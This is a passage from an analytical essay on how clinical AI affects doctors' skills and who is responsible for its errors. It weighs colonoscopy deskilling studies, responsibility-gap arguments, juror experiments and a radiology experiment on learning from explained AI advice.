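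The most discussed evidence comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the live video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied such a system, and Zhou (2025) summarises and criticises their study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The centres introduced the system in late 2021 and then used it only on some dates. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those they performed without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

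Before the introduction, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Romańczyk told reporters that the result was a surprise and, according to Fortune (2025), blamed it partly on overreliance.

AI may not have caused the drop in detection, because other things changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the system arrived. Tired or hurried doctors may have found less. Zhou adds that the study does not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could greatly affect detection.

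The patients also differed, but the higher share of men in the later group (45%, compared with 38% in the earlier one) would be expected to raise detection, because the doctors were more likely to find adenomas in men. In the raw figures, the odds of finding an adenoma in the later group were 0.73 times those in the earlier group. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and other factors, the ratio was 0.69, a slightly larger fall.

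It is also unclear what the doctors had lost. Osmani doubts that people with more than 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou cites an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues that fits this idea, since people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when AI was marking them. A doctor used to waiting for the marks may search less thoroughly without them. The distinction doesn't help the patient being examined, but a doctor can probably correct a habit much faster than she can relearn a skill. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the growths the doctors missed were probably mostly the less dangerous ones.

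### Norway and Japan

Two larger studies have not found the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The figures below are the percentages of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

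| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| 6 experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on, but the improvement seems not to have lasted. After adjusting for differences between doctors, the researchers found that the odds of finding a polyp in the last period were 1.03 times the original odds, which is practically no change. Without that adjustment, the group appears to have kept more than half of the gain, mostly because the three doctors who had started with the lowest detection rates performed 299 of the group's 678 examinations in the first period and only 56 of 476 in the last.

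For the experienced doctors, the ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This is consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, although the two studies counted different things.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers tested their unaided detection, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A study from Japan does not fit this explanation very well. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes 53 doctors who performed 4,712 colonoscopies, some with AI and some without, over three years. They were still using AI too, yet their unaided detection did not fall. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the others stayed about the same. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over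 such a long period anyway, which could hide some deskilling.

More worryingly, a letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI as in those with it. The letter proposes that the AI's marks draw doctors' attention from dangerous growths to trivial ones. If so, the doctors' unaided skill was intact and the harm occurred while they were using the system.

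*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the Polish result as an early signal that could have other explanations. The Norwegian and Japanese results are further reason for caution. The evidence also does not quite match the sceptics' claim that skill declines whatever the system explains, because the colonoscopy systems marked a spot on a screen without giving a reason. At most, these studies show that people may search less well after software has done some of the searching for them.

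### Pilots and accountants

The Polish researchers see a parallel in aviation, where they say too much automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. They make the comparison in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a reply to several letters, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). They cite a 2016 simulator study of airline pilots by Haslbeck and Hoermann, which found that recent practice was a better predictor of how precisely pilots flew by hand than total experience. A captain with thousands of long-haul hours, mostly on autopilot, may therefore fly less precisely by hand than a junior colleague who lands several times a day.

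Over longer periods people can forget whole tasks. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes research by Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team on accountants who had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Ten years of disuse is a much more believable cause of lost knowledge than three months in which doctors still did many examinations unaided.

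### Trainees who never learn the skill

The accountants had once known how to do the work. In *never-skilling*, a person fails to acquire a skill because a system did the work during training. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing the term alongside deskilling and "mis-skilling", which is close to false learning. Ke, Liu and colleagues applied it to medical education in a 2026 article in *Nature Medicine*. Cottingham (2026) reports that they propose three ways it could happen. Students may not learn to reason because the AI supplies the answers, they may not learn when to trust its output and when to check it, and they may lose the ability to notice that they are unsure. A doctor with the second or third problem could still have a good record for years, as long as the system was right.

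This worry is plausible but has little direct evidence. Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, calls it a risk model and a research agenda because nobody has yet shown the causal effect in clinical trainees. The Norwegian study cannot settle the question because even its least experienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before they used AI.

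The best experimental support comes from another profession. Lenharo reports a randomised trial at Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The assisted group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors, which come closest to testing what a person needs to supervise a machine. However, the trial covered only one task, so it doesn't show that relying on AI would stop someone from learning a profession.

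The optimists' best answer is that AI doesn't have to supply the diagnosis. Monnerat distinguishes systems that deliver answers from those that ask questions and give feedback, and expects the second kind to support reasoning. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a related finding from educational research, the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners can become useless or even disruptive once they have a framework of their own. If that holds in medicine, trainees have the most to gain from a system that guides them, but also the most to lose if it answers for them.

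### Skills that can lapse, and practice for the rest

Some lost skills do patients no harm. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it.

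Van de Sande and colleagues make a similar case for colonoscopy. If AI reliably spots growths, doctors can spend less attention watching every frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do about the growths. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only where hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the system is absent, faulty or misleading.

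Surgeons could let their open surgery skills lapse to the extent that newer techniques replaced open surgery. But a doctor who supervises a detection system still needs to be able to detect growths herself, because the system can miss them. If it marks a fold of healthy tissue, she can look at the fold and dismiss it, but nothing on the screen prompts her to look for a growth it missed, so she will find it only if she was already searching. As long as she is responsible for missed growths, she cannot safely lose the skill of searching for them.

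Patients might still benefit on average. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. If AI raises detection by 8 percentage points when it is on, and reliance on it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off, patients benefit overall once a clinic uses AI in more than 43% of examinations (6/14). This estimate is very rough because it combines results from different countries and assumes that AI use caused the whole fall in the Polish study. Budzyń and colleagues also raise the possibility that doctors in the trials' comparison groups had already lost some skill through using AI, in which case the 8-point gain is an overestimate.

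The usual proposal for preserving a skill is to practise it with the system off. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods without AI, either in routine work or in simulation, and to keep separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, which draws lessons for medicine from aviation, suggests that hospitals should perhaps keep AI from trainees until they reach basic competence.

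The evidence for these measures is thin. Pilots who had practised more recently were more precise, which makes it plausible that practice helps, but this is only a correlation. The Polish study gives reason for doubt, because its doctors still worked without AI on many days and each did about 34 unaided examinations in the three months after the system arrived. If the fall in detection was real and AI caused it, that much practice did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and they showed no decline.

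Alternating days with and without AI might fail for lack of feedback, which also limits what radiologists learn on an ordinary shift. On a day without AI, a doctor cannot tell if she is searching less carefully than before. A second examiner or a recorded video could show her, but would take extra time. It is unknown whether this would work. Mori, who took part in both the Polish and the Norwegian research, told Lenharo in 2026: "There is no established solution against deskilling right now."

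## The arguments over who should answer for a decision

The case for preserving a doctor's skill at finding growths assumes that she should answer for the ones she misses. Perhaps she should not, if software finds them better than she does and she can't follow how it works. Jourdan largely takes human responsibility as a premise, because the stakes are high and the systems are opaque and make errors. That is enough for a dissertation on how people and systems can work together, but it does not show that people should stay responsible if the systems get much better, since engineers are trying to reduce both the errors and the opacity.

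### Errors and missing facts

In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study of bleeding in the brain, AI alone detected 95.91% of the bleeds and radiologists using AI detected 98.91%. The AI also raised false alarms on 12.65% of scans without a bleed, compared with 0.17% for the radiologists. The AI missed 45 bleeds and the radiologists missed 12, with no overlap.

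These numbers are a good reason to have a radiologist look at the scan, but a weaker reason to make her responsible, because a second AI system that makes different mistakes might also have caught the 45 bleeds. The numbers could also change. The radiologists' 12 misses presumably happened because someone overlooked or dismissed a correct warning. Suppose a later system missed only 5 bleeds, and radiologists caught those 5 but still missed 12 that the system had found. Fewer patients would then go home with an undetected bleed if no radiologist took part.

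A similar argument is that humans should be responsible because they have context the system lacks. The radiologist overruled the 82% warning partly because of an earlier scan. A pilot may know that a passenger is having a heart attack, which makes the nearest airport better than the one the software suggests. In both cases, developers could give the system the missing fact, which would make this argument much weaker.

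Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, argues that a doctor needs to know what matters to a patient before deciding on treatment, because no prediction, however accurate, can settle the choice without that knowledge. Holm's example is a patient called Hannah, who might refuse the treatment with the best survival rate because it would end an activity she lives for, or because her religion forbids it. This seems right, and it will stay right as systems improve. But Hannah could tell a machine her values too, so the argument mainly supports her own authority over the decision. It supports the doctor's authority only to the extent that Hannah needs a person to think the decision through with.

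### Which way opacity points

Holm also describes two views on whether doctors may use systems they can't understand. On the Validation View, a doctor may rely on an opaque system once it has passed tests like those for drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, the doctor also needs to know why the system produced a particular output.

Supporters of the Validation View point out that doctors already use many treatments that nobody fully understands. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) give the usual examples in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods. Other people's minds are opaque too, and a colleague's stated reasons may be a rationalisation. Hatherley and colleagues accept that this is a powerful argument against giving up opaque systems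 altogether. But they think a less accurate system could be better for patients if doctors understood it, because the benefit depends on what doctors do with the output.

Holm considers what a doctor owes her patient and concludes that accuracy can be enough for some medical decisions, but not for those that doctor and patient are supposed to make together. In an example from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but not why it ranks this operation above less drastic treatments, so they have little to discuss.

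Opacity is therefore an odd reason to hold the doctor responsible. If nobody can tell why the system recommended the operation, she can't either, so she is badly placed to answer for following its advice. Opacity may be a good reason not to use a system, but once a hospital has decided to use it, opacity counts against blaming the doctor.

### Blame, amends and the motive to take care

Even a far more accurate system would not be a suitable target for blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and considers whether a court could try the weapon itself. The court could destroy it, but Sparrow argues that this would not be punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that would make people feel they owed it something if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow also holds that the relatives of the dead are entitled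 to know who was responsible and what the reasons were, and a patient's family seems entitled to the same.

Language models can already write something that reads like an account of their reasons, but accountability in Bovens's sense also requires that the forum be able to impose consequences. A hospital board can withdraw a system, but this is more like recalling a faulty pump than disciplining a doctor. The software also has no money to compensate anyone. These problems remain however rarely the system is wrong. Even if it made only one fatal mistake in a million cases, the patient's family would have nobody to question unless a person or an organisation was responsible for the system.

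This is the best reason for keeping responsibility with people, but it shows only that *someone* has to answer for the decision. A manufacturer or a hospital can also explain itself, apologise and pay compensation, and can usually pay more than a radiologist.

The prospect of blame also gives people a reason to be careful. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers may keep selling unsafe systems if they never have to answer for the harm. The same reasoning applies to doctors, since a radiologist who may have to defend her report has a reason to check the scan again.

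However, a motive only helps people who can act on it. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews and earned extra money for every correct answer. Those who worked alone were right 55.5% of the time. Those with advice from an AI that was right 86% of the time did no better, at 53.9%, because they stuck to their own answer in 72% of disagreements. Despite the bonus, they apparently couldn't tell when the AI was right and they were wrong.

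### The responsibility gap

There may be decisions that someone has to answer for but nobody can fairly be held responsible for. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives. For ordinary products, the instructions determine who is in control. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to the house, the owner is to blame, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. Neither of them can predict what a machine will do if it keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap.

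One of Matthias's examples is a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, which can cause patients expense and distress. Because that choice was sensible and the system's limits were openly known, it would be unfair to blame the programmer for a particular false alarm. Matthias considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but dismisses the idea in a footnote because the system was meant for places without such an expert. Matthias adds that the machines would be unnecessary if an expert were available for each one.

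The footnote excludes experts such as radiologists and pilots who use decision support, so the gap may not arise for them. The gap also seems narrower when a model stops learning before a hospital installs it, because the developers can at least measure how often it errs, although they still can't predict which patients it will get wrong.

Sparrow gives two reasons to doubt that an expert closes the responsibility gap permanently. One is that the requirement for an expert may not last. Sparrow thinks requiring a person to approve every attack would work for a while, but armies would come under pressure to drop the requirement because combat is becoming too fast for human decisions and an enemy can jam the link to the operator. Hospitals that bought a system to save time face a milder version of this pressure.

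The other reason is that a person can make the final decision without having much control. Sparrow describes research on cockpit systems that turn radar data into icons, which show a fighter pilot whether each object is probably a friend or an enemy. If an icon is wrong and the pilot fires, the pilot has made the decision, but based on false information from the software. By Matthias's standard, the pilot's responsibility is doubtful, because control requires knowing the facts.

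Two replies to Sparrow come from other writers on military robots. In one, *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, which they call a "blank check". Victims would then have someone to question, but it is less clear that blaming that person would be fair. That depends on whether the person accepted voluntarily. A general might have a real choice, but a radiologist whose employer has bought the software and whose job includes signing the reports has much less of one.

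Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues instead that people at different levels of the chain of command share responsibility. Hospitals divide decisions in a similar way. One person chose the system, another decided how many scans each radiologist must read with it, and the radiologist decided about this patient. Even if no single person controlled the whole outcome, each may have controlled part of it.

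### Air France 447

Responsibility may also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which began when ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors. Without them, the autopilot stopped working, and the aircraft switched to a mode in which the computer no longer prevented dangerous manoeuvres. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft began to stall, meaning that its wings were at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. Pilots recover from a stall by pointing the nose down.

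The pilots had enough time to do this, but the cockpit made it harder to understand what was happening. Neither of the two pilots at the controls could feel what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

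The official French report listed several causes, including the system's feedback and the crew's training. American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish doesn't absolve the pilots, and accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall, but objects that the industry gave much of the control to software and left all of the responsibility with the pilots. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, mainly monitoring the systems, so the industry was partly responsible for their lack of practice.

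Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. When a technician quickly typed commands in a certain wrong order, the machine delivered radiation while its display showed that it had not, so the technician would try again. Patients sued the manufacturer, and the *New York Times* blamed a computer mistake. Elish points out that the public heard about the accidents only after months of investigation had found the fault, and that the technicians could detect it only from patients' reports of pain.

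The comparison suggests that operators are most at risk of unfair blame when they could see that something was wrong but were poorly equipped to deal with it. A radiologist who accepts a false 82% warning is more like the pilots than the technicians, because the evidence against the warning is in the image in front of her, and people can easily say afterwards that she should have noticed it.

### Makers and institutions

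Some writers therefore argue that the organisations behind a system should be responsible. Lima and colleagues argue that developers should answer for the harm their systems do, because they profit from the systems and usually have the most money to compensate victims. But they don't think developers should always bear the responsibility alone. A developer can't stop a hospital from using a system on patients it was never designed for.

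Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, think that organisations also owe doctors an *institutional explanation*, which tells a doctor why she should rely on this system in this clinic. They argue that she needs this before she needs a heatmap, which describes only one output. An institutional explanation would cover what the designers were trying to achieve, which patients they tested the system on, what they did to avoid bias and who will check that it stays accurate. They give the example of a Google system that detected eye disease in diabetics with about 90% accuracy on well-lit, centred photographs. In real clinics many photographs were blurred or dark, the system often couldn't read them, and it became a burden to the nurses. No explanation of a single output would have revealed this problem, and the nurses couldn't have solved it by being more careful.

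But if all responsibility moved up to the developer and the hospital, the radiologist would have less reason to look for the patient's scan from eight months earlier. The developer doesn't know about that scan and will never meet the patient. It seems fairer for each party to answer for what it could have known and changed: the developer for error rates and known limits, the hospital for workload and training, and the radiologist for what she could have seen on the scan.

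### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for *meaningful human control*, which would make people responsible for such a system. In Lima and colleagues' summary, the tracking condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons that matter to people in the decision. The tracing condition requires someone to understand what the system can do and what its use may lead to.

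A developer might set a lung system to flag anything with even a slight chance of being cancer, because missed cancers make the company look bad. Tracking then fails, because the settings don't account for the harm of needless biopsies, which doctors also care about. Tracing fails if the system does badly on scans from one manufacturer's machines and nobody at the hospital knows, unless someone at the developer knows and has a say in how the hospital uses the system. A radiologist who clicks "accept" on every scan would fix neither failure.

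This reply to Matthias is useful because people can understand what a system does without predicting every output. A hospital that knows its system misses about 4% of brain bleeds, and plans for those misses, has some control over the result. The reply's weakness is that it leaves open how much understanding is enough. Almost any tested system would qualify if knowing its average error rate were sufficient, but hardly any would if the person had to know when a particular output was wrong.

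### What explanations do to blame

An explanation could help the radiologist meet the stricter standard and also give her something to say to the review board. Buijsman cares most that a person can explain the final decision, which may be possible even when nobody can explain the system. The radiologist who ordered another scan can give a complete answer without mentioning the network, by saying that the nodule had a smooth edge and had hardly grown in eight months. Buijsman therefore wants to avoid arrangements in which the system in effect decides and the person only checks.

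Hatherley and colleagues likewise separate explaining how someone reached a judgement from justifying it. A heatmap can at most help with the explanation. To justify a biopsy, the radiologist would have to find something in the highlighted region that suggests cancer. A display helps her answer for her decision if it leads her to a reason she can check herself, but otherwise she can only cite the system's output.

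Lima and colleagues worry that explanations could obscure developers' responsibility for a decision. People tend to blame those who act for bad reasons, so a system that gives reasons may itself seem blameworthy. People who receive explanations may also seem to have more control than they do. Someone who learns why an algorithm rejected them, and what would have changed the result, can appear partly responsible for it. Because developers choose what an explanation contains, they could use it to draw attention away from their own decisions. Lima and colleagues mainly discuss the people affected by a decision, but they note that users may also absorb responsibility from developers. A lawyer could, for instance, ask a radiologist how she missed something that the software's heatmap had pointed to.

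Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) tested some of these arguments in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, which reports three experiments with 1,153 people in total. In one of them, 406 participants read about a woman who went to an emergency room with nausea and discomfort in her arm. An AI system classed her as non-critical, and after eight hours she either saw a doctor or died of a heart attack. The system either gave no explanation, cited her lack of pre-existing conditions, or cited the fact that she was a woman.

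An ordinary explanation made no clear difference to how much people blamed the system, its developer or the hospital. The sexist explanation increased blame most for the developer, while the patient's death mainly increased blame for the hospital. Participants also rated, from 0 to 6, how far each party had a duty to make sure the decision was correct. They gave the hospital 4.71, the developer 4.40 and the system 3.26.

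These results are evidence against the fear that explanations shift blame to the machine, at least when the explanation is one plain sentence. They also offer little support for the hope that explanations direct blame to the right people, since blame depended on whether the stated reason was outrageous. We can learn little about radiologists from either result, because the user in this story was a hospital, and no doctor reviewed the classification before the patient's long wait.

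### How the public judges doctors who disagree with AI

Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits, one about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The researchers varied what participants learned about the AI.

| What participants read about the missed bleed | Share who sided against the radiologist |
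|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its "no bleed" results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found it | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's explanation of why jurors are hard on such mistakes even without AI. Once someone has pointed out an abnormality on a scan, lay people can see it too, and they find it difficult to excuse a trained specialist who missed it. An AI warning probably makes this worse, because it shows the bleed was detectable at the time. Bernstein suggests people also think of AI as magic that gets everything right, which would explain why they became more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate.

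How the radiologist worked also affects how people judge a mistake. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up with 282 participants, nearly 75% sided against a radiologist who had read the scan once, but only 53% sided against one who had read it twice and reached the same wrong conclusion. People seem to give some credit for visible effort, even when it didn't help the patient.

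In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, they did not judge the doctor less harshly for rejecting the advice than for accepting it.

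All of these people read short descriptions and answered alone. Real jurors hear experts and argue with one another, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a courtroom. The direction of the results still counts against the argument that blame makes people careful, because fear of blame might make them defer to the AI instead. A radiologist who knew about the results would have a selfish reason to go along with the AI, especially when it raises an alarm. If she wrongly overrules a warning, three in four jurors may side against her, whereas accepting a false warning would probably lead to an unnecessary test, which seldom results in a lawsuit. If radiologists went along with a system that raises false alarms on more than 12% of healthy scans, they would order many unnecessary tests.

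### Recognising bad advice

People may find it harder to stay careful when a system is more accurate. Buijsman describes a study by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate put in less effort and did worse overall than those whose system was 75% accurate. The result may not carry over to radiologists, but it is a reason not to assume that people who can catch errors will keep looking for them when errors become rare.

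The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the person can in practice recognise bad advice. Those who want the radiologist to remain responsible imagine that she has the earlier scan open and can see that 82% is too high. Elish describes pilots whose stall warning returned each time they did the right thing. If the radiologist had the time, skill and information to see that the system was wrong, it is fair to ask her why she followed it. If she did not, her signature gives the family someone to hold responsible, but it was other people who could have prevented the harm.

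## The radiology experiment on learning from explained advice

A radiologist's ability to recognise bad advice could grow or shrink as she works with a system. In *Promoting Learning Through Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Ellenrieder, Kallina and colleagues (2023) tested which happens and whether explanations make a difference. Jourdan later included this brain tumour experiment in the dissertation. According to TU Darmstadt's *Evaluating Brain Tumours with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the paper won the best paper award at the largest conference on information systems, ahead of more than 1,300 others. The experiment comes close to a direct test of the optimists' claim, because doctors worked with advice on some scans and then had to work without it.

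### Three rounds of five outlines

The participants were 42 doctors in the radiology departments of German hospitals. Eighteen had less than a year of clinical experience, 16 had one to three years, and eight had more. The researchers mainly recruited beginners because beginners find the task harder and have more room to improve.

The task was to outline gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on MRI scans without including the surrounding swelling. This is difficult because waterlogged tissue often surrounds a fast-growing tumour and shows up on some scans as a bright area much larger than the tumour itself. The doctor could scroll through the whole brain in three directions, but drew on a single slice that the researchers had chosen.

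In each round, each doctor outlined one tumour without help, then three similar tumours with advice, then the first tumour again without help. Every doctor saw the same scans and completed three rounds, two on high-grade gliomas and one on low-grade gliomas, for 15 outlines each. A round took 6 minutes and 43 seconds on average.

The advice was a semi-transparent coloured layer over the scan, which doctors could switch on and off. The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to one of four versions for the whole experiment. Accurate advice was correct for more than 90% of the tumour area. Poor advice was less than 50% accurate, missed large parts of the tumour and marked a lot of healthy tissue as tumour. Half of the doctors saw the suggested area in one colour. The other half saw the red, yellow and green confidence heatmap and the system's average confidence in the area it had marked as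 tumour.

### Scoring an outline

The researchers scored each outline by its *intersection over union*. This is the area the doctor's outline shares with the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover together. A perfect outline scores 1, and one that misses the tumour completely scores 0.

Suppose the tumour covers 100 pixels. A doctor's first outline covers 120 pixels, and 80 of them are tumour. The two areas together cover 100 + 120 − 80 = 140 pixels, so she scores 80/140 = 0.57. Her second outline covers 105 pixels, and 90 of them are tumour. The total is now 115 pixels and her score is 90/115 = 0.78, a rise of 0.21. She loses points both for missing tumour and for including healthy tissue, so she can't improve her score simply by drawing a bigger outline.

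This measure can detect small changes in skill, whereas earlier experiments had mostly counted answers as right or wrong. The correct outlines came from outside the system, in a public collection of scans that people had outlined by hand and experienced neuroradiologists had approved, so a doctor who merely imitated poor advice would score badly. But a higher score means only that the doctor drew more like an expert, so the experiment could not test Jourdan's bolder hope that people might learn patterns no expert knows.

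The doctors also rated their confidence in their outlines on a five-point scale. Jourdan gives the changes in score and confidence equal weight as measures of learning.

### How the four groups changed

The table shows the average change between the first and second attempts at the same tumour.

| Advice | Doctors | Change in score | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, unexplained | 11 | +0.14 | +0.61 |
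| Accurate, explained | 10 | +0.27 | +1.30 |
| Poor, unexplained | 10 | −0.22 | −1.10 |
| Poor, explained | 11 | +0.08 | +0.27 |

Ellenrieder and colleagues predicted that accurate advice would produce gains, that explanations would increase those gains, and that poor advice would cause false learning, which explanations would reduce. But the group given poor advice with explanations improved slightly, and the researchers concluded that some radiologists had learned from the system's mistakes.

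Several doctors felt they had learned something. One found it hard to say what, because "it's not like learning vocabularies", but thought they had become better at telling healthy from diseased tissue. Another had not dealt with brain tumours for a long time and felt more confident after the refresher. Such impressions are weak evidence by themselves. *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* (2026) warns that explanations may give people a sense of understanding without actual learning. In this experiment, though, the groups that became more confident also became more accurate.

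The doctors who received poor, unexplained advice performed worse and became much less confident. Jourdan counts both changes as false learning. But the drop in confidence looks more like confusion than a firm wrong belief, and a confused doctor might at least ask a colleague.

### A surprisingly large gain

A gain of 0.27 is very large after advice on only three scans. In *Automated segmentation of brain metastases with deep learning*, doctors outlined tumours that had spread to the brain, and an algorithm's help raised their median Dice coefficient (twice the area two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas) from 0.87 to 0.92. This is equivalent to a rise in intersection over union from about 0.77 to 0.85, a gain of 0.08. Jourdan's doctors apparently gained more than three times as much while working with the system switched off.

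They must have started lower, since nobody can gain 0.27 from a starting score above 0.73. Jourdan does not report the starting scores. One possible explanation is that many doctors included the swelling on their first attempt. For example, an outline of 250 pixels that contains the whole 100-pixel tumour scores 100/250 = 0.40. If the advice on the next three scans shows the doctor that swelling doesn't count, she might then draw 120 pixels, 95 of them tumour, and score 95/125 = 0.76. This would help a beginner, but she would have learned one rule about what to include, which a colleague could have told her in a sentence, and would not necessarily have become much better at seeing where a tumour ends.

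### No group without advice

Every doctor in the experiment received advice of some kind, so nobody knows how much they would have improved by outlining three more tumours alone and then returning to the first. People can get better at outlining without AI. In *Manual prostate MRI segmentation by readers with different experience*, the proportion of accurate outlines by novices rose from 47.5% in the first round to 84.0% in the third. The novices got expert feedback after each round, unlike Jourdan's doctors, so practice alone would probably have had a smaller effect. In *Potential of E-Learning Interventions and Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Contouring Skills in Radiotherapy*, a control group without AI also drew two of the structures more accurately after some teaching.

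Even a modest effect of practice would change how we interpret the results. If practice alone had raised scores by 0.10, accurate advice would have added 0.04 without explanations and 0.17 with them, while poor advice with explanations would have reduced scores by 0.02. There would then be no sign that anyone had learned from the system's mistakes.

The doctors who received poor advice with explanations may have ignored much of it and benefited from the practice. One of them was the physician who noticed that the yellow lay mostly in the swelling. This physician had experience with brain tumours and already knew that swelling isn't part of the tumour, so the decision to leave it out came at least partly from that knowledge.

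Comparisons between the groups are more reliable. The researchers assigned the doctors at random, and every group practised on the same scans, so practice should have helped them all about equally. With poor advice, the doctors who saw explanations did 0.31 better than those who did not. With accurate advice, the difference was 0.13. Scores in the group with poor, unexplained advice fell by 0.22 even though practice should have raised them, so bad advice on three scans apparently made these doctors worse at outlining a fourth.

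### The same tumour, minutes later

A good test of learning uses new cases and includes a delay. The doctors ended each round by re-outlining a tumour they had first outlined only minutes before. This weakens the test only somewhat, because they never saw advice on that scan and so could not copy an answer from memory. To improve, they had to apply something from the three scans in between.

However, the researchers had chosen those three scans because they resembled the first. A doctor might have carried over the rough size or shape of the outlines she had just seen, which would not help her with a different tumour the next day. The researchers also measured improvement on only three tumours, so the results may not hold for others.

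Jourdan acknowledges at the end of the dissertation that the experiments on learning mainly concern short-term memory. Peter Buxmann, who also worked on the experiment, was less cautious in TU Darmstadt's announcement of the award, saying that the future lay in explainable systems from which users can learn and "make better decisions in the long term". An experiment that lasted 20 to 40 minutes, including interviews, is no evidence for this claim, though it may turn out to be true.

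### Confidence without reasons

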